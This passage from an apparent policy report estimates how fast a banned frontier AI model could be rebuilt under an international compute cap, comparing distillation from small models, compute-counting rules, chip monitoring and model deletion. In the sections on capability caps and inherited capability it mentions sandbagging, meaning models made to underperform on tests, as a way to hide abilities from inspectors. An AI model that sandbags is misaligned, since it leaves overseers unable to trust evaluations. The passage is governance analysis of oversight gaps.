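The savings from rewriting and stacking are also measured against different baselines. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure already includes the benefit of rewritten text, so rewriting keeps a rebuilder from needing more compute than that but doesn't lower the figure. Stacking does lower it, but hardly depends on permitted models, because the builder can quickly train the small starting model.

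Some methods also conflict. Long training makes a small model a better teacher for distillation but a worse starting point for building a larger one, so a builder may need a different small model for each method.

Savings in post-training don't reduce the computation needed for pre-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training, or a sixth of the total. Cutting it a hundredfold would therefore reduce the total by a factor of only about 1.2. If reinforcement learning took half of the total, as it may in newer models, the same improvement would reduce the total by a factor of about 2.

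Together, these results suggest that small models alone would give a multiplier between 1 and 2, relative to a frontier run that already used rewritten text. This is a judgement based on experiments far smaller than a rebuild. A large archive of solutions from deleted frontier models might raise the figure, mainly by reducing the compute needed for post-training. No experiment with small teachers supports a multiplier of 10 for a whole frontier run, so the last column of the table is best read as a stress test.

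### When preparation takes longer than training

Preparation time is harder to estimate than training time. Six months seems a fair guess for a group that includes former frontier engineers, based on how long others took to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning models. A group without such engineers, or one starting ten years into an agreement, would probably need longer.

Acquiring chips takes no time for a state that keeps its chips, and a decade or more if governments have scrapped both the chips and the factories. The next table uses four months for building a data centre, the fastest construction that Finke cites, and a guess of one year for a hidden group to gather 10,000 chips. Those chips would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. All times are in months, and C is again 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

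| Builder | Preparation | Chip acquisition | Training | Total | Total with m = 2 | Total with m = 2 and half the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with 100,000 H100s running | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| State with the same chips but no data centre | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Hidden group with 10,000 H100s | 6 | 12 | 48 | 66 | 42 | 39 |
| Group with 16 H100s | 6 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

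For the state whose chips are running, preparation takes longer than training. Halving preparation time would save three months, compared with 2.4 months from doubling the multiplier. A multiplier of 10 would cut the total only from 10.8 months to 6.5. With a million H100s, training would take two weeks, and preparation would account for nearly all of the rebuild time.

Training takes most of the hidden group's time, and a multiplier of 2 saves two years, which is long enough to affect whether inspectors find the site before the model is finished. Small models could therefore matter a great deal to a builder with several thousand chips. They make no practical difference to the group with 16 chips, which would need a multiplier of more than 800 to finish training within three years.

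Adding the three terms can overstate the total, because a builder can write code and prepare data while waiting for chips. If the state without a data centre did this work while building one, construction would add nothing to its 10.8 months.

The time saved is large enough to affect whether an agreement is stable. In Gan's example of two rival states, the agreement fails once the time to respond drops below 6.89 months. A multiplier of 2 combined with halving the preparation time would bring the first state's rebuild time below that level, though neither would do so alone.

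### Permitted models as research staff

A permitted model can shorten preparation by writing training code, cleaning data, running small experiments and grading outputs. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work the model can do. If half of a six-month preparation is programming and a model makes that programming five times faster, preparation takes 3.6 months. Even if the programming took no time, three months of other work would remain, such as waiting for test runs and deciding what to try next.

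The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

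The estimate is based partly on a combined index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

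Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that public models' scores alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

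Google reached the opposite conclusion about its own research in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true if AI speeds up many tasks while something else, such as the supply of chips, limits overall progress. If they conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it assessed the question directly.

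Performance on tests may also be a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Task length is measured by how long a person would take. Extending METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes). The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it can't rule out that Anthropic is further ahead.

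Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain a gap that large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times moved the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A more likely cause is that real research involves messier tasks than the tests do.

Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that require judgement to METR's tests. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that the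 measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

This weakness would matter less to a rebuilder than to a company at the frontier. Engineers who have built such a model already know which methods worked, so more of their work is programming rather than choosing a research direction. But this advantage fades as they retire or forget the details.

### How much of this carries over to small models

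These findings about the pace of research all concern frontier models. METR's evidence covered Anthropic's released and unreleased models, and Google's report is about Gemini 4 Argon. Under a strict cap, such models would have been deleted before the rebuild began.

Small models would probably help much less. The best of them score only about a third as high as the leaders on Artificial Analysis' index, and even Epoch AI's more favourable estimate from 2025 put small models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. On that estimate, a small model of December 2026 would at best resemble a frontier model released between late 2025 and mid-2026. METR thinks AI contributed less than other factors to the acceleration of late 2025, which suggests that the models of that time helped only modestly.

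The direct evidence on small models comes from narrower tasks, such as rewriting web pages, and doesn't show that a small model could find a fault in a training run on thousands of chips.

Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. It therefore matched their scores from early September, when METR's investigation at Anthropic was under way. If Kimi K3.1 Pro survived, a rebuilder would still have a model close to the public ones from the period in which METR measured a doubling, though not to Anthropic's unreleased ones.

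By a rough calculation, AI makes research 1.7 times as fast if it accounts for 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9. If that speed-up applied throughout a six-month preparation, it would save about two and a half months, slightly more than a multiplier of 2 would save on 100,000 H100s. If Google's finding held instead, AI would save almost nothing. For a rebuilder with only small models, the saving should fall towards the lower end of that range.

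### The case for a margin of two to three years

Some supporters of an AI pause want the most capable permitted models to be at least two to three years away from dangerous ones, meaning models that could improve themselves without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. Because AI helps to build its successors, they expect progress to be fastest in the last part of that gap, and they expect estimates of its length to be badly wrong. If governments aim for a three-year gap but overestimate it by a factor of three, they still have a year to discover a violation and respond, whereas the same error with a one-year gap leaves them four months.

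One such proposal, from September 2026, would delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. It assumes that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. The times in the table are a good reason to delete these models. A state with 100,000 H100s would first need about 11 months to rebuild them, so it would reach self-improving AI in roughly two or three years instead of one or two. Deletion would also remove the best research assistants, which could slow the preparation.

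But small models could reduce that gain. With a multiplier of 2 and half the preparation time, the 11 months would shrink to about five. If Kimi K3.1 Pro remained available, deletion might set AI back by little more than that model's three-month lag, although catching up without a frontier model to learn from could take longer. Published weights limit how far back governments can push the starting point, so the proposal would also limit chips, and tighten that limit if someone released a model above the cap.

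### The case for relying on chips

Others think that controlling chips would keep a rebuild slow no matter which models survived. People can copy a model's weights in minutes and hide them on a drive, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They would look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption data, inspections and intelligence work.

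The next table gives the number of H100s at which training alone would take a given time, again for 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Training time | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 years | 13,000 | 6,700 | 1,300 |

If nobody could gather more than 1,300 H100s, training would take three years even with a multiplier of 10, far higher than any measured for small teachers, so governments would not need to know exactly how useful the surviving models were. A shortage of chips would also slow preparation, because test runs and AI research labour both need them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computation to run their own models as outsiders do. A rebuilder with few chips could keep the same model and still get far less work out of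 it.

This argument holds only if the chips are out of reach, and supervision alone doesn't ensure that. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s would have its chips at once. Its rebuild would then take months, so its preparation time and surviving models would matter again.

Progress in training methods is the slower threat. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 2 × 10^24 five years later. A thousand H100s could then train it in two months without help from any permitted model, and 16 could do it in about ten years. Progress would probably be slower under an agreement that prevented large experiments. The MIRI draft's limits on research are meant to slow it further, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods could weaken their agreement.

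## Which caps leave the route open, and what would narrow it

A builder who has decided to break an agreement will ignore its cap in the final training run. Until then, the cap limits how much of the work the builder can do legally and how capable the permitted models become. Caps differ greatly in how tightly they limit both, and the rules for counting computation make a large difference.

### What a builder can prepare under each cap

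A parameter cap leaves the route most open. It stops a developer from enlarging a permitted model beyond the limit, but not from training a small one for years on text from any teacher model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two unnamed language models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap of a billion parameters would ban the larger model and allow the smaller one, which used 1.7 times as much computation.

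Developers can also add computation without adding parameters, as Thinking Machines did by repeating layers in Inkling 2 Mini. A parameter cap does not limit how much computation a model uses after training, so a permitted model could make a million attempts at one problem.

A training-compute cap limits how long a model is trained as well as its size, but it may not cover computation done outside the final run. Epoch AI points out that distillation uses computation in three places: training the teacher, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the student. Policies typically count only the student's training. They also tend to leave out reward models and the generation of practice tasks. A builder could also split the training into a chain of runs, each within the cap and starting from the previous run's weights.

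A capability cap covers every route in principle, because it applies to the finished model. But test results depend on how the tester runs the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, although its weights were the same. Developers can also train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues add that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, since the tester may not have drawn it out.

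| Preparation | Parameter cap | Training-compute cap | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling a stronger teacher into a permitted model | No limit | Limits the student's training, but usually ignores the teacher's | Applies once tests reveal too much ability |
| Training on text written by models | No limit | Limits the training; counting rules decide about the writing | Same |
| Enlarging a permitted model | Stops it at the size limit | Limits the new training; counting rules decide about the old | Same |
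| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | No limit | Limits it, if the model's attempts count | Same |
| Using more computation to answer | No limit | No limit | Depends on how much computation the tests allow |

### Counting the teacher's work

Some duties under the European Union's AI Act already depend on how developers count training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold doesn't cap training compute, but negotiators could borrow the Act's rules for counting it.

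The European Commission's guidelines interpret the law without binding developers or courts. The table compares them with the rules that Erben and colleagues propose.

| Does the developer count the computation for... | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| training the final model? | Yes | Yes |
| training a teacher? | No | No |
| writing private training text? | Yes, including text it discards | No, if the text could also train other models |
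| writing public training text? | No | No |
| training weights that it reuses? | Yes | Yes: the sum for models merged into one, but only the largest total for a mixture of experts built from several models |
| training a separate reward model? | No | No, unless the two models train each other |

Erben and colleagues describe their approach as inclusive by default. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

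AlphaGo Zero shows why the second question is necessary. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through continuations and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from the result. A rule that counted only the learning would miss 99.8 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search too, because the positions the search produced were useful mainly for training that version of the network.

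They treat ordinary synthetic text differently, because a developer can store it and use it to train any number of models. The computation for running a teacher counts toward the limit if the teacher supplies probabilities during training, but not if it writes out its answers beforehand and the student trains on the saved text, although the student may learn much the same things either way. A developer near the limit would have a reason to choose saved text.

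The Commission and the study both exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, which is much larger than the difference between their rules. The extra training of R1's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. By the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token, generating those solutions took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.5 × 10^22 if R1 made 50 attempts for every one that DeepSeek kept. Training R1 itself took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 250 times as much as the student's extra training and the 50-attempt generation combined.

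### Why generated text is hard to trace

Erben and colleagues leave reusable text out for practical reasons. A developer may keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred, so two identical passages can represent very different amounts of computation. Some datasets also mix text from many models, such as UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers from 17 models. The companies behind many of those models have never disclosed how much computation they used. An auditor who finds a passage in a training set often can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

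The Commission counts everything the developer generated, including discarded answers. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. This is workable for a developer's own text because the developer can keep records. The Commission exempts publicly available generated text because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But developers can easily get round the rule by publishing their text before training on it.

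Better records would do little to narrow the route to a rebuild. Generating ten trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about 0.3 per cent of the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model on them. Erben and colleagues would let developers omit detailed accounts of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, and generating the text would usually qualify. For a cap, which model wrote the text matters more than how much computation the writing took. A thousand solutions to problems that no permitted model can solve may be more valuable than a trillion tokens of rewritten web pages.

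### Two remedies for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to cover models that learn from others. The first would apply the teacher's rules to the student whenever the teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the teacher's developer had never released it. The second would lower the threshold about tenfold, to match the compute saved by reusing a model. In Europe, a model trained with help from an existing one would then come under the stricter rules at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25.

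A rule that students inherit their teacher's status is a better fit for a regime that deletes frontier models. If R1 was above the limit, for example, the rule would cover its students. It also avoids estimating how much compute the student saved. But it is hard to decide where inheritance stops. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3, so a strict reading could cover almost any model trained on the recent web. A looser reading would need a minimum amount of teacher text, but a few billion well-chosen tokens already make a large difference.

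New York's RAISE Act came closest to this approach. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. New York amended the act in March 2026, and published summaries disagree about whether it still covers distilled models. Even if it does, a minimum cost is a weak safeguard. Training R1's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions would have cost less than $1,000 at the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

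The tenfold reduction is harder to justify for a rebuild. Much of the evidence for it comes from students smaller than their teachers, and the rest comes from reinforcement-learning agents. One agent matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Others needed 10 to 15 times less computation to match an earlier agent, but only two to five times less to surpass it. A rebuilder has to surpass the earlier model, and experiments with language models suggest an even smaller saving. So a tenfold reduction is probably too strict for a large model with a weak teacher, and may be far too lenient for a small model with a frontier teacher.

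Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest lower thresholds for enlarged models, based on savings of 20 to 76 per cent. In Europe, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. They would count fine-tuning computation towards a model's total only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They calculate that about that much extra training measurably improves a model.

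DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case for such rules because its training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Limit for further training of DeepSeek-V3 | Effect above the limit | Would it apply to R1-Zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 per cent | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | The training counts towards the threshold | Yes |
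| European Commission, one third | 10^24 FLOP | An outside company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it | No |
| MIRI draft, fixed limit | 10^23 FLOP | The agreement bans the run | Yes |

A cap that copied the Commission's rule, which was not designed to detect new abilities, would miss one of the largest documented improvements from post-training. Even a 15 per cent cap may be too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, using less than a tenth of the original computation. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o 48 per cent, partly because o1 also used more computation to answer.

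Pistillo and Villalobos would also count the computation used to run a model. They would treat a 10^24-FLOP model as roughly a 10^26-FLOP model if a developer ran it with a thousand times the usual computation per answer. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation because customers, not developers, usually decide how much to use. If a model's weights were published, no developer could control it.

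The law has changed since Pistillo and Villalobos finished their work at the end of 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order they discuss, and the California bill they use for comparison had already failed. They also thought the AI Act did not address reused models. The Commission's guidelines have since settled part of that question. Developers count the compute used to train weights they reuse, but not the compute used to train a teacher model.

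### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. They explicitly include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play, so a developer could not avoid the cap by calling a long run something other than pre-training. But generating text with an existing model does not optimise any parameters, so it falls outside the definition.

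The definition leaves reinforcement learning partly unclear. A model's attempts are part of the process that improves it, so the computation used to generate them arguably counts. But a developer could generate the attempts first, check them with a program, and later train on the ones that passed. The training would then be a small, separate run, even if generating the attempts had used far more computation.

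The draft also has no rule for adding up the computation in a chain of runs. It bans "any post-training run" above the limit, without the word "cumulative" that appears in the European law. Seven runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each continuing from the last, would exceed the computation used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could refuse once they saw the pattern. They would not see a chain of runs just under 10^22 FLOP, because runs that small need no report. A group with 16 H100s could use as much computation as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in about 14 months without reporting any of its runs. One clause restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but it does not define when several runs count as one.

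The post-training limit is much stricter for large models than for small ones. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on 520 billion tokens, which is more than the highest estimate of the total text three Chinese companies collected from Claude. A developer could train the same model on 52 billion tokens without reporting anything, and that is about 13 times as many as the models distilled from R1 needed. The limit therefore blocks heavy reinforcement learning on a large surviving model but does little to stop a small model from learning from a frontier archive.

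The draft treats any further training of an AI older than the agreement as post-training, which has a limit of 10^23 FLOP, while a new AI has a limit of 10^24. If a developer stacks four copies of an old model to make a larger one, it is unclear whether the result counts as the old AI or a new one. It is even less clear if the developer shrinks the old weights and adds noise to them. The draft also doesn't mention merging several models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The Commission would add up the training behind all the merged models.

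Inspection is the draft's best protection against inherited capability. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must report all training code and data and give inspectors access to them. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they may demand changes. They can request copies of the model during training, and the agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

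The draft requires inspectors to check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list. That list could exclude distillation, but the draft doesn't say what would be on it. Someone checking only the code would also be unable to tell a saved set of a frontier model's answers from ordinary training data. Inspectors who looked at the data could refuse it, although no clause requires this. A clause banning text from models above the cap would fill this gap for honest developers, but inspectors would still struggle to recognise such text if someone hid its origin.

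The draft lets people run existing models, and some of its safeguards would not stop them from using those models to generate training data. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than running a model. But models in such a data centre could still write trillions of tokens or solve millions of checkable problems. In August 2025 the drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for their use to bring superhuman AI much closer. They warn that monitoring will become harder as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since then.

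The research ban covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, so it should cover new forms of distillation, data generation and model growth. People would still know the methods that are already public. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, provided it does not advance general ability. Researchers training a model on mathematical proofs could claim this exemption, yet the reasoning the model learned might help with other tasks.

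Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here, partly because a single invention can bring sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview. But a few people working on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

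### Limiting chips

A limit on chips works against all the technical routes, because a rebuilder needs hardware whichever method it uses. The more small models help, the smaller the data centre inspectors have to find. A frontier run of 2025 size, finished in three years, would need about 13,000 H100s without help, or 1,300 with a compute multiplier of 10. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. At the multipliers measured so far, a secret rebuild would need a site near the size they think inspectors could probably find, but at a multiplier of 10 it might go undetected.

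Inspection would burden governments, which would have to register private chips, move small clusters into monitored buildings and admit foreign inspectors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object, since inspectors might learn secrets from their data centres. The draft therefore allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That protects secrets, but other parties may see the arrangement as unfair or as a way to hide a training run.

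Inspection also fails if a government expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on annual chip production, so that no country could build up a large reserve before leaving. They also envisage chips that the agreement's governing council could switch off remotely, but cite an estimate that a version secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the only sure protection against such a breakout is to have fewer working chips.

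Destroying the chips would lengthen the rebuild most, but it would also take away the medical, scientific and everyday services that run on them. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because they think it can work and that keeping the chips has large benefits. Their case for monitoring is stronger against secret projects than against a state that breaks the agreement openly. To stop such a state, they rely on other countries being willing to impose sanctions or disable the data centres in time.

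### Lowering thresholds as methods improve

Governments could lower the limit on computation each year to offset better training methods, but the required reductions soon become impractical. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years after the agreement begins | Threshold that keeps ability constant | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still need two years |
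|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 H100s |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days | 0.07 H100s |

After five years, a home computer could reach the banned level, which would be below the level at which developers now have to report a run. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Lowering the thresholds can therefore make up for a few years of slow progress, but it can't replace a limit on research.

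Developers would also object that they can't plan long projects under a limit that keeps changing. Governments can't easily tell how far to lower it either, because experiments that measure progress in training methods are very expensive. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold twice a year. For now they would raise it to 10^26 FLOP, so that officials can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. That makes sense for a law that selects models for scrutiny, but a cap is meant to limit what models can do, so it should fall as training methods improve.

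The draft partly addresses the measurement problem by having officials evaluate the mid-sized models that developers train under supervision, to learn how much ability a given amount of computation produces. The head of the agreement's technical body could then lower a threshold immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China. A schedule that lowered the threshold automatically unless both objected would be harder to block, but it would risk banning harmless models if progress turned out slower than expected.

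### Limiting inherited capability

An agreement could ban new training on the outputs of deleted models and require companies to destroy their archives. A few former frontier companies hold the most valuable material, and governments could order them to delete it along with the weights. But governments could not realistically find every copy of the text that customers and competitors have saved.

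Deleting company archives would also destroy evidence that safety researchers need and work that customers have paid for. An exception for supervised research could preserve some of this, but it would leave a copy that someone could steal. Deletion still seems worthwhile, even if much of the public text survives, because replacing the archives with small models' own work would be slow or impossible for the hardest problems.

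If governments announced a deletion date months ahead, companies could spend those months distilling their best models into small ones that the agreement would allow. R1's students needed so little training that a company with plenty of chips could make hundreds of them. A rule that applied only to text written after the agreement began would allow them all. To prevent this, negotiators could choose an earlier cut-off date and subject later students to the same rules as their teachers. Innocent developers who had trained on public data would then have to prove where that data came from.

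Testing can reveal inherited capability without tracing any text. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported training compute. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would stand out for its mathematics, but so might a model with better data or a new training method. An unusual score is therefore a reason to inspect a model's training data, but it doesn't prove a violation. A developer could also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means making the model deliberately underperform on tests.

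### Deleting some permitted models

Governments could lower the starting point directly by deleting the most capable permitted models, but they could not recall weights that have already been published. The best of these are only about three months behind the frontier on public tests. A ban would mostly affect people who obey it, such as universities and hospitals that would lose useful tools, because a group planning a secret rebuild would keep its copy.

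A ban could still stop hosting companies from offering the model, make new copies harder to get, and give inspectors a reason to investigate if they found it in a data centre. But the model would still be usable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft could run it. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible lower limit. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which would be enough only if the weights were compressed to about five bits per parameter or less.

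Governments can do more about weights that nobody has published yet. If they stopped the release of stronger models before an agreement began, the best surviving model would fall further behind the frontier with every month of progress, and deletion would delay rebuilding for longer. But governments would have to restrict open models now, for an agreement that may never exist. Much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies, who rely on open weights to study and adapt models without depending on a few large developers.
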